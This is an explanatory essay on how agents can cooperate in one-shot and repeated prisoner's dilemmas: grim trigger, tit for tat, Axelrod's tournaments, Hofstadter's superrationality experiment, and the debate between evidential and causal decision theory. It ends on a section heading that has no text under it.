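# Cooperation between agents that condition on each other's decision procedures

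## The prisoner's dilemma and cooperation enforced by punishment

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute studying game theory for possible use in nuclear strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the name and the story come from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted an audience of psychologists to understand the idea. In the story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but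 get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

Most explanations of why self-interested players cooperate depend on the players meeting again. A player who defects today can expect the other to defect tomorrow, which deters both from defecting. A smaller literature in philosophy, economics and computer science studies games that are played only once. Players in these games cannot retaliate, in the sense of acting against another player because they have observed that player defect. Cooperation is still possible when each player's choice depends on the other's decision procedure, which is the rule, program or way of reasoning that the other uses to reach a choice. Two players can make the same choice using different decision procedures. For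 example, both may cooperate, one because of a coin toss and the other because she never defects.

### The payoffs

The examples throughout use one table. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs can be pictured as a game in which each player starts with one unit and either keeps it or sends it to the other player, who receives three. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* uses the name "donation game" for dilemmas in which a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a larger benefit *b*. Here cooperating means sending the unit, so *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, with the starting unit added to every payoff.

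If the other player cooperates, you get 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gets you 1 more in both cases, so it is the dominant choice. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives the same argument for a secret trade between strangers who will never deal with each other again. Each has promised to leave a full bag in the forest. If the other bag is full, you do better by leaving yours empty because you get the goods for nothing. If the other bag is empty, you still do better by leaving yours empty because you avoid being cheated. To follow this argument, each player needs to know only their own payoffs and need not assume that the other is rational or even sane.

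A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperating lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator can go from 0 to 1 by defecting too. So mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

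A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst the other player can do to you is defect, and your best response is to defect too, so your minimax payoff is 1.

### When cooperating pays in a single game

The dominance argument holds the other player's choice fixed while yours varies. This kind of reasoning is sometimes plainly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled, when studying makes passing more likely.

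People disagree about what to do when your act is evidence about the other player but does not affect them. One example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who think alike, know it, and have no contact. If you cooperate, you have strong evidence that your twin cooperates too, but you have not caused them to.

Causal decision theory is the view that you should weigh an act only by what it causes. Your choice doesn't influence your twin's, so your twin is equally likely to cooperate whatever you do, and you get 1 more by defecting. Evidential decision theory is the view that you should weigh an act by what you would expect to be true, given that you perform it. You expect to get 3 if you cooperate, because you expect your twin to cooperate too, and 1 if you defect.

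Evidential theorists can point out that pairs of twins who reason evidentially do better than pairs who follow dominance. Causal theorists answer that each cooperating twin, facing the same partner, would have received 4 by defecting. For them, a good decision, in the encyclopedia's phrase, "aims for the good and not just signs of the good." The two sides disagree about whether news about something you cannot change should count as a reason to act, and philosophers have not settled the question. A causal theorist can still agree that it is rational to cultivate a cooperative disposition beforehand, if others will detect it and respond, while calling the cooperative act itself irrational. So it matters a good deal whether a player picks an act or a decision procedure that others can see.

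Both theories can use the same arithmetic. Let *p* be the other player's chance of cooperating if you cooperate, and *q* their chance of cooperating if you defect.

- Cooperating gives you 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise: 3*p* on average.
- Defecting gives you 4 with probability *q* and 1 otherwise: 1 + 3*q* on average.

In this table, cooperating is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + 3*q*, or equivalently when *p* − *q* is greater than one third. The difference *p* − *q* is how much your cooperating raises the other's chance of cooperating, and it measures the dependence between the two choices. With *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.1, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.3. If *q* is 0.7 instead, cooperating is still worth 2.7 but defecting is worth 3.1. Defecting is then better even though your partner is very likely to cooperate if you do, because they would probably cooperate anyway.

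Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what counts as raising the chance that the other player cooperates. Evidential decision theorists count any dependence between the players' choices, including the kind between twins, while causal decision theorists count only causal influence. Isolated players who choose once have no such influence on each other.

The rule is this simple because defecting gains you 1 whatever the other player does. With the payoffs that Hofstadter treats as standard (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator when only one cooperates), defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 4*q*, and the dependence you need grows with *q*.

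### Grim trigger

In the repeated game, the same two players meet in every round, and after each round there is a fixed probability δ that another follows. Economists often treat δ instead as a discount factor, the weight a player puts on next round's payoff compared with this round's, but the mathematics is the same.

The simplest way to use the future is a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for the rest of the game. Hofstadter's name for it is Massive Retaliatory Strike. Suppose your partner plays grim trigger and you are deciding whether to defect. The two options are worth:

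- Cooperate throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Defect now and from then on: 4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, which means δ is at least one third. More generally, let T be the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the totals as R/(1 − δ) and T + δP/(1 − δ), using a different letter for δ. Setting them equal yields a threshold of (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third.

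If δ = 0.5, which is above the threshold, cooperating throughout is worth 3/0.5 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 1 = 5. If δ = 0.2, which is below the threshold, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting is worth 4.25, so the threat of punishment is too weak to prevent defection. When δ is above the threshold, waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help either, because the chance of another round never changes and the player faces the same choice in every round.

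Grim trigger is a pure case of a deterrence model, in which the prospect of later punishment sustains cooperation. The threat is credible because neither player has to act against their own interest to carry it out. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best response to permanent defection is to defect too. As long as the threat deters both players, neither carries it out, so they sustain cooperation with very little loss.

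### Tit for tat, and the price of mistakes

Tit for tat, a milder strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so it responds to a single defection with a single defection.

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. He asked game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played every entry against every other. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the shortest of the 14 entries and won. Axelrod sent everyone a full analysis, advertised for more competitors and received 62 entries for the second round, which tit for tat also won. It won by getting many different programs to cooperate with it. As Hofstadter notes, it did not outscore any partner in a head-to-head match, and its design means it never can.

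Tit for tat's second victory depended partly on chance and on the other entrants. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original program code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen came first in 31%. Tit for tat also benefited because many entrants knew it had won the first tournament and wrote programs that would cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added about 200 later strategies, several trained by machine learning took most of the top places, and the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th.

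Against tit for tat, cooperating now lowers your payoff by 1, but it makes your partner cooperate instead of defect in the next round, which is worth 3 to you if that round happens. The next round happens with probability δ, so you do better by cooperating when 3δ is greater than 1, or when δ is greater than one third. This is the one-third rule from the single game with a delay, because cooperating now raises your partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by δ.

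Tit-for-tat works less well when players make mistakes or misread each other's moves. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. The other defects in response while the first returns to cooperating, and they then take turns defecting. Each alternately earns 4 and 0, an average of 2 instead of the 3 they earned by cooperating. A second accident can leave them both defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on the dilemma reports that in a long game, with any error rate above zero and below one half, two tit-for-tat players end up with the same average payoff as two players who choose at random. In the common table that average is (3 + 1 + 0 + 4)/4, or 2, and a smaller error rate only means that the players take longer to fall to it.

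Grim trigger fares worse. If each move goes wrong 1% of the time, two grim-trigger players can expect about fifty rounds before the first error, after which both intend to defect forever. The threat of punishment is therefore harmless to the players only when they have perfect information. Once they can misread one another, they have to carry out undeserved punishments, which hurt the punisher as well.

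Unlike grim trigger, tit for tat sometimes requires a punishment that the punisher would be better off skipping. After one accidental defection by the other player, a tit-for-tat player who retaliates gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, while one who overlooks it gets 3 in every round. Overlooking the defection is worth more whenever δ is above one third, the same range in which tit for tat can support cooperation at all.

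One remedy is to forgive some defections at random, but if a player forgives too many, defecting against them becomes profitable. The encyclopedia gives a formula, from Per Molander's 1985 work, for the largest share of defections a player can safely forgive in a long game. With the payoffs used here, that share is two thirds. A player this generous always cooperates after you cooperate, and cooperates two thirds of the time after you defect. The difference between these probabilities is one third, so the formula's limit is the point where the one-third rule would stop favouring cooperation.

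When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1% chance of flipping, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and the ranking changed substantially. Borufsen's program, which has ways of breaking out of alternating defections, came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues add that the test is slightly unfair, since the entrants might well have made their programs more forgiving if the rules had mentioned errors.

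### What repetition allows, and when it fails

Grim trigger can enforce much more than steady cooperation. According to the folk theorem for repeated games, every achievable outcome that gives each player at least the minimax payoff can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. (Many versions require each player to get strictly more than the minimax payoff.) The idea of the proof is that the players settle on a pattern of play, and if either departs from it, both defect from then on. A player who departs gains once and then gets the minimax payoff, 1 per round. If the pattern gave that player more than 1 per round on average, and the player cares enough about future payoffs, the loss is bigger than the gain.

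The pattern can be unfair. Suppose Ann cooperates only in odd rounds while Bob cooperates in all of them. Ann averages 3.5 per round and Bob 1.5, which is still more than the 1 he would get if the arrangement collapsed. With δ at 0.8, the threat is enough to keep him cooperating. He is most tempted to defect in a round where both are supposed to cooperate, and even then staying in the arrangement is worth about 8.3 to him, while defecting is worth 8. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, at any δ. So the folk theorem explains how cooperation can last among self-interested players, but it does not predict that they will cooperate, or on what terms.

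Punishment can sustain cooperation only if the game has no known end. Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. In round ten there are no later rounds in which to punish defection, so both defect, just as they would in a single game. Both know this will happen whatever they do in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round. Defection in every round is therefore the only equilibrium in which both players' strategies remain best responses at every point in the game. Hofstadter illustrates the temptation to defect with a trader who secretly learns, after years of honest monthly exchanges, that his partner is about to die.

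In long games of known length, however, people mostly cooperate until the last few rounds, according to the encyclopedia. One explanation is that the argument works only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this too, and so on. If you even slightly suspect that your partner might reward cooperation, it can make sense to cooperate for most of the game.

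Backward induction also requires that both players can reconsider. If your partner is a machine fixed to play grim trigger for ten rounds, it will not defect early in anticipation of the end, so your best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Here, knowing your partner's decision procedure and that it cannot change is enough to keep cooperation from unravelling before the last round.

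### People against a grim-trigger robot

Experiments on repeated games usually pair people with each other, which makes the results hard to interpret. Someone who cooperates may fear punishment, like the other person, or be guessing what the other will do. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed most of this ambiguity by having people play against a computer and telling them that it played grim trigger.

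Each player earned 75 points for mutual cooperation and 30 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 120 and a lone cooperator 15. The threshold for these payoffs is (120 − 75)/(120 − 30), or 0.5. Each participant played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities: 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7. The best policy was to cooperate throughout the eight games with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.7 and to defect throughout the other sixteen. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before starting, and in each round they saw the move the robot was about to make before choosing their own. The main samples were 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, supervised online, and 149 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In 2025 the researchers ran another version in person with 101 other students and mostly longer games, with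 continuation probabilities up to 0.85.

| | Students, online | Mechanical Turk workers | Students, in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation at probability 0.1 | 9.5% | 25.5% | 15.4% |
| First-round cooperation at the highest probability | 76.25% (at 0.7) | 73.8% (at 0.7) | 77.7% (at 0.85) |
| Followed the best policy in every round | 2 of 100 | 1 of 149 | 3 of 101 |
| Cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game | 52% | 54% | 60% |

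The first two rows are good evidence that the prospect of punishment influences people's choices. The robot always cooperates in the first round, so a participant's choice in that round is no evidence of what the robot is doing. Kindness towards a computer program is an unlikely motive, and it would not explain why cooperation rises so steeply with the chance of another round. Duffy and colleagues also calculate from a survey of earlier experiments that cooperation among inexperienced people playing one another would rise only from about 46% to 56% as the probability of another round increased from 0.1 to 0.7. The students facing the robot responded far more strongly, probably because they knew what it would do.

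The model describes individuals badly. It predicts a jump from no cooperation to full cooperation at 0.5, but in the data cooperation rises gradually, and more than half of each main sample cooperated in the first round at 0.4, where defecting earns more points. The last row of the table fits the theory even less well. Once a player has defected against grim trigger, the robot will never cooperate again, so cooperating only loses the player points. Some of this cooperation may have been due to slips or curiosity, but about a quarter of the online students cooperated after defecting in at least three separate games.

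Many participants also cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently trying to guess which round would be the last. The chance of another round was constant, so the number of rounds already played could not help them predict the end. Duffy and colleagues compare this behavior to the gambler's fallacy. It became more common with practice, rising from 10% of games in the first half of the online students' session to 14% in the second.

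When the probability of a second round was 0.1, nine in ten of the online students defected in the first round. In a single game, that probability is zero. The one-third rule still applies, because it requires the other player's cooperation to depend on yours but not to come later. With no next round, this dependence could come from a belief that people who reason alike will choose alike, which Hofstadter called superrationality, or from a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

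## Hofstadter's 1983 experiment and the argument that like reasoners choose alike

In 1983 Hofstadter tried to find out whether clever people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. He wrote to twenty friends, with *Scientific American* putting up the prize money, and described the results in his June column for the magazine. He later reprinted the column, with a postscript, in *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

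Each friend had to reply with one letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, which counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were in dollars and matched the common table, except that defecting against a cooperator earned $5 instead of $4. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57. If everyone defected, each would get $19. A single defector among nineteen cooperators would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. Hofstadter asked his friends to make as much money for themselves as they could, without trying to beat anyone, and told them not to count on sharing the winnings afterwards. They could not consult anybody and had to phone in an answer and a reason on the day the letter came. He remarked that they were all about equally bright and hoped they would see what that implied.

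Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector got $43 and each cooperator got $15. Any cooperator could have got $39 by defecting.

Several of the defectors gave the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the choice to two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since his decision would not affect what the others chose. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical puzzles, called the problem a "horrible dilemma" and defected with regret. Axelrod, whose tournaments had shown how well cooperation can do in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played only once.

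Hofstadter had expected most of his friends to cooperate, and the early replies dismayed him. Even the cooperators he quotes disappointed him, because he thought they cooperated for the wrong reasons. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about a small sum earned by cooperating than a larger one earned by defecting. Charles Brenner did not want an international magazine to record him as a defector. As Brenner's answer shows, the experiment was flawed because Hofstadter printed people's names, so their choices could have consequences after the game. The subjects were twenty friends of one man, so the result is weak evidence about people in general, but it does show that bright people don't automatically arrive at the argument Hofstadter had in mind.

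Hofstadter did think his friends were alike in a weaker sense. He thought someone who had heard from seven of them, five defecting and two cooperating, could fairly project the final count of 14 defections to 6 cooperations. Similar people under similar pressures tend to split in similar proportions, just as two distant counties can vote alike in election after election without influencing each other. This kind of likeness makes a group predictable, but Hofstadter needed a stronger claim about reasoning to show that one friend's cooperation is strong evidence that another will cooperate.

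### The argument step by step

Hofstadter thought that if reasoning alone can determine the correct choice, every perfectly rational player in the same position will find it. Similarly, two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, because they are doing the same calculation.

The idea was older than his column. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces it to a 1966 book by Anatol Rapoport, who later submitted tit for tat to Axelrod's tournaments, and to a 1977 article by Lawrence Davis. Rapoport did not press the argument and later favoured a different way out of the dilemma. Howard's version, with the payoffs from the common table, goes like this:

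1. Both players are fully rational and have all the relevant information. Each knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on.
2. The other player is therefore very similar to you and in the same situation.
3. Whatever you eventually decide, the other will decide too, just as two good students get the same answer to the same sum.
4. If you defect, you will both get 1. If you cooperate, you will both get 3.
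5. So you should cooperate.

Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational. They must be rational, rely on each other's rationality, rely on each other's reliance on it, and so on. According to the entry on superrationality at LessWrong, an online forum where much of the later discussion took place, he never published a full theory of it and worked mainly through examples.

Hofstadter took care to show that the argument doesn't depend on telepathy. If everyone is asked to divide 507 by 13, and the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on your desk, correcting your own answer from 49 to 39 doesn't change theirs. It changes only what you expect them to be. In the same way, if you reason your way from D to C, you should revise your guess about the letters the others have already written.

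The argument depends heavily on the move from step 3 to step 5. Players who are bound to choose alike may both cooperate or both defect, so someone who believes in dominance can agree that they will choose alike and conclude that all rational players will defect. Hofstadter concludes that they should cooperate by comparing the two outcomes as though your decision determined which one occurs. Evidential decision theorists accept that comparison, but causal decision theorists reject it.

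### When like reasoners should randomise

Like reasoners do badly in some games if they all have to take the same action. Hofstadter's example is the Platonia dilemma, in which an oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to anyone who replies by telegram, provided that exactly one of them does. They can't contact each other or agree to share the money. Nobody wins if all twenty reply or if none of them does.

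The way out is for all of them to use the same decision procedure, with a die in it. Each player sends a telegram with probability *x*, rolling separately. With *N* players, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is

*Nx*(1 − *x*)^(*N* − 1).

The slope of this expression is *N*(1 − *x*)^(*N* − 2) × (1 − *Nx*), which is positive until *x* reaches 1/*N* and negative after. So the best probability for twenty players is 1/20. The chance that somebody wins is then 0.95^19, or about 38%, which gives each player a chance of about 1.9%. Nobody replies about 36% of the time, and two or more players reply about 26% of the time.

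Many people objected that a player whose die comes up wrong has nothing to lose by replying anyway. Hofstadter answers that a player who would do this never really decided to abide by the die. If the players reason alike, the others would ignore their dice too, and twenty telegrams would arrive. The players in this game share a procedure and still act differently, so the likeness that superrationality requires is in how people decide.

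Randomising doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma with the common payoff table. If both players cooperate with probability *x*, each expects a payoff of 1 + 2*x*, which is highest when *x* is 1. Randomising can help in versions of the game where a lone defector and a lone cooperator together earn more than two cooperators, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

### How alike the players must be

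An evidential decision theorist doesn't need certainty that the other player will make the same choice. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *p*, whichever choice you make.

- If you cooperate, you get 3 when the other matches you and 0 otherwise: 3*p* on average.
- If you defect, you get 1 when the other matches you and 4 otherwise: *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*.

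Cooperating is better when 3*p* is greater than 4 − 3*p*, which means *p* is greater than two thirds. The other player cooperates with probability *p* if you cooperate and 1 − *p* if you defect, so the degree of dependence is 2*p* − 1. This exceeds one third when *p* exceeds two thirds, so the condition is the same one-third rule as before.

| Chance of a match | Degree of dependence | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
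|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

With Hofstadter's payoffs the bar is slightly higher, at five sevenths.

The same reasoning works for a group. Suppose that *k* of the nineteen other players reason just as you do, and that your choice tells you nothing about the rest. With the common payoffs, if you cooperate you lose 1 in each of your nineteen games and gain 3 from each of the *k* players. Cooperating leaves you better off only if 3*k* is more than 19, which takes at least seven like-minded players. None of the friends whose reasons Hofstadter reports seems to have reasoned as a superrational player would. A self-interested superrational player who knew this should have defected.

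### Lewis and the causal answer

Four years before the column appeared, the philosopher David Lewis had connected the dilemma to Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, you can take or leave a thousand dollars in a transparent box. Either way, you get the contents of an opaque box, which holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor expected you to leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. Your choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box, so taking the thousand makes you a thousand dollars richer than leaving it would, but usually only people who leave it get the million.

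Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, describes two prisoners who can each take a thousand dollars, and who each receive a million if the other declines the thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and for each prisoner it differs from Newcomb's problem only in that the million depends on another person's choice instead of a prediction. But one way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same position and watch it. Lewis points out that the most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament.

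Evidential reasoning can favour cooperating even when the other person is a poor replica. Lewis calculates that it favours leaving the smaller prize when the average chance that the two choices match is above (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the smaller prize divided by that of the larger. For prizes of a thousand and a million, the threshold is 50.05%. In the common table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and the other's cooperation raises it by 3, so *r* is one third and the threshold is two thirds, as before.

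Lewis would take the thousand, however certain he was that the other prisoner would decide as he did. His choice doesn't affect whether the other takes theirs, so taking his own leaves him a thousand dollars better off in either case. Nagel declined to cooperate for the same reason. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) cites a 2014 survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem and about 20% gave the evidential one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with Lewis.

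Leslie (1991) thought Lewis had failed to see the force of his own points. Leslie imagines a double in another half of the universe who must do whatever Leslie does. To get a bird killed there, Leslie only has to throw a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and holds that it is just as good as real causing for getting things done. A causal theorist can reply that the double's throw would still not be an effect of Leslie's. The example also depends on a guarantee that the double will act as Leslie does, and there is no such guarantee when the other player is only similar to you.

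The two sides agree in one case. Oesterheld imagines a trustworthy being who tells you that it will copy you tonight and have you play against the copies tomorrow. A causal decision theorist should spend today becoming someone who will cooperate, by self-hypnosis if necessary, because a change made before the copying causes the copies to cooperate too, while a change made tomorrow won't affect them. This doesn't give a causal theorist any reason to cooperate with people who already exist and happen to think alike.

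### Does the argument assume what it has to prove?

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the argument the "fallacy of the twins". In *Game Theory* (2007) he argues, among other objections, that players in a prisoner's dilemma choose independently by definition, so if their choices correlate at all, they are playing a different game. He adds that if the players are identical twins whose genes determine their choices, there is really only one player.

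This conflates two kinds of independence. Lewis's prisoners can't influence each other, but each may still learn something about the other from their own choice. People can be in that position with exactly the payoffs in the table, and they still have to decide what to do, whatever the game is called. Binmore adds, correctly, that defecting is dominant even if the players have correlated information, but evidential decision theorists object that dominance is the wrong test when a player's choice is evidence about the other's.

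His other objection is harder to answer. Step 3 is the claim that the other player will match you *whatever* you decide. Suppose that Alice and Bob are both rational and only one of the two choices is rational. Then Bob will make that choice. If Alice made the other one, she would be acting irrationally, and Bob's rationality gives her no reason to think that he would follow her. So from the premise that both are rational, Alice can infer that they will agree if she chooses correctly, but not what Bob would do if she didn't, which she needs to know to compare the two options.

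Oesterheld's account contains a partial reply. While Alice is still thinking, she doesn't know which choice is the rational one. If she trusts her reasoning and it leads her to cooperate, she learns that cooperating is rational, and therefore that Bob will cooperate too. This may describe an undecided player correctly, but a player who already finds the dominance argument convincing knows that Bob will defect, and will defect too.

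Oesterheld prefers to start from similarity, which seems the better defence. If you played against near-copies of yourself, one of whom had forgotten a childhood memory while another was better at basketball, they would very probably choose as you do, whether or not the choice was correct. Lewis also notes that partners may be alike because they are irrational in the same ways. This version doesn't need step 1, but it does need evidence that the players are similar in the respects that matter, and it wasn't enough that Hofstadter's players were clever and were his friends.

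### The player who is like you until the last step

A player who accepts the whole argument and expects the other player to cooperate may then be tempted to defect, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3.

Scott Buresh, one of Hofstadter's friends, assumed that everyone would go through the same mental process as he had. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. He then worked out that he would earn about three times as much by defecting, and defected. But he didn't consider that the others might be doing the same calculation.

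Hofstadter replies with a story about two concerts on the same night. You badly want to hear the first, and you hope that your friend Jane, who has exactly your taste, will go to the second and tell you about it. But if she shares your taste, she will also choose the first, and if she doesn't share it, her report is worth less to you. A player who hopes to defect against a cooperating twin has the same problem, because the reason to expect the twin to cooperate is that the twin thinks the same way.

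The reply works only if the players also reason alike at the last step, and they may not. Let *s* be the chance that the other player considers the last step too and does whatever you do there. Otherwise they stop early and cooperate. If you cooperate, you get 3 either way. If you defect, you get 1 with probability *s* and 4 with probability 1 − *s*, or 4 − 3*s* on average. So you should cooperate only if *s* is more than one third. A player who is confident of thinking further ahead than the other has no evidential reason to cooperate. Howard avoids this difficulty by replacing people with programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

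### The conditions for cooperating

Buhler, in *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, tries to list everything that has to be in place. Both players have to face the same problem. Two players are "decision-entangled" if whatever one of them does is evidence that the other does the same. For Alice to believe this about Bob, she needs some confidence in each of the following:

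- They use compatible decision theories. An evidential theorist who cooperates and a causal theorist who defects are not entangled, however similar they are otherwise.
- They form beliefs in similar ways, so that similar evidence leads them to similar conclusions, and neither can change this alone.
- They have seen compatible evidence.

She also needs some confidence in superrationality itself. A causal decision theorist playing against his own copy may know that they will choose alike, yet they will both defect.

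The post's appendix, *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, calculates how confident she must be in the entanglement to cooperate. With the payoffs in the common table, a fully superrational Alice should cooperate if she thinks the chance of entanglement is above one third, regardless of how likely Bob is to cooperate if they aren't entangled. If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, the threshold depends on that likelihood and lies between one third and one half.

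The one-third threshold is harder to reach than it sounds because all three conditions must hold together. If Alice gives each a 70% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is 34%, just above the threshold. If she is also unsure about decision theory, and weighs the evidential and causal verdicts by her confidence in each, she should cooperate only if the chance of entanglement multiplied by her confidence in the evidential view exceeds one third. If that confidence is also 70%, the product is 24% and she should defect. To justify cooperating, all four figures would have to be about 76%.

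A commenter on the post objected that only the players' beliefs matter, not how they arrived at them. Buhler replied with the case of a machine that always cooperates. If Alice cooperates because she believes that her choice and the machine's depend on each other, she gives up 1 for nothing, since the machine would have cooperated anyway. The commenter seems right about what is reasonable for Alice given her beliefs, but Buhler is right that those beliefs can be false and cost her money.

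Binmore had made a related point in the 1980s, warning that a player must be able to cope with opponents who reason differently (quoted in Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). He compared a player who can't to the bridge expert who usually loses but explains that the play was correct.

Cooperation can also break down because of what the players believe about each other's beliefs. In his postscript, Hofstadter describes a game invented by his friend Bob Wolf. Twenty people each have a button, and anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought everyone should obviously refrain, but Wolf said he would push. A slight doubt about one of the others is a reason to waver, and if you are wavering, the others probably are too. Hofstadter calls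 this escalation "reverberant doubt". If each of the other nineteen refrains independently with the same probability, the expected payoff from refraining exceeds $100 only when that probability is above about 89%. Cooperation is less fragile in the prisoner's dilemma with the common payoffs, because a small doubt still leaves the degree of dependence well above one third.

Knowing too much about the other players can also prevent cooperation. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' postcards and tells you, very reliably, that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect. Your own choice now gives you almost no new evidence about theirs, so you should defect. You should also defect if the postal worker says that all of them will cooperate. If every player hears such a report, they all defect and do worse than they would have without it.

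Learning how other people chose quickly weakens the dependence between your choice and another person's. Suppose you start out thinking that every cooperation rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and your own choice is your only data. By the standard updating rule, you should put another person's chance of cooperating at two thirds if you cooperate and one third if you defect. The degree of dependence is the difference between these chances, one third, which is exactly at the threshold. If you then learn that two out of seven other people cooperated, the chances become 40% and 30%, and the dependence falls to one tenth.

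Oesterheld suggests that players could protect themselves by deciding what is best before they hear any news, and committing to do it. They would then cooperate whatever the postal worker said. This commitment would be hard for a self-interested player to keep after hearing that eighteen people are about to defect.

### Agents that never meet

Oesterheld thinks the conditions for superrationality rarely hold between people on Earth, who usually know a good deal about how others behave. He proposes applying superrationality to agents so far away that they can never interact with us. If the universe is large enough, or if there are many universes, other intelligent beings probably exist, and some of them will think about problems like this one much as we do.

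His example is an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. With the same effort, the agent can either gain 1 unit by its own standards or produce 100 units for distant agents with other values, for instance by creating a society whose members make art and do science. Somewhere else, an agent who cares about art may live in a world full of both art and suffering, and could relieve the suffering while giving up little. If the two reason alike, each can take its own choice to help as evidence that the other will help. For a single pair with these numbers, cooperating is worthwhile whenever the degree of dependence is above one hundredth. This threshold is much lower than in the common table because the gain is so large compared with what each agent gives up.

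Nobody in this scheme can retaliate, since nobody observes whether the others cooperated. Oesterheld argues that you should benefit even superrational agents who can do nothing for you, because your choice is evidence of how other agents, who can help you but whom you can't help, will choose. In his view, each participant should act on a weighted sum of all participants' values, with weights that give everyone the same gain from the arrangement.

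Oesterheld calls this an extraordinary claim, and it requires several things to be true. The distant agents have to care about what happens in our part of the universe, and we have to be able to guess what they want. Oesterheld thinks the study of biological and cultural evolution provides at least weak evidence for such guesses. The agents must also make decisions in a similar way to us but have different values, since with the same values there would be nothing to trade. Distance prevents us from learning what the other agents have chosen, which removes one obstacle to cooperation but also means that nobody can ever check whether they are cooperating.

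## A program that cooperates only with its exact copy

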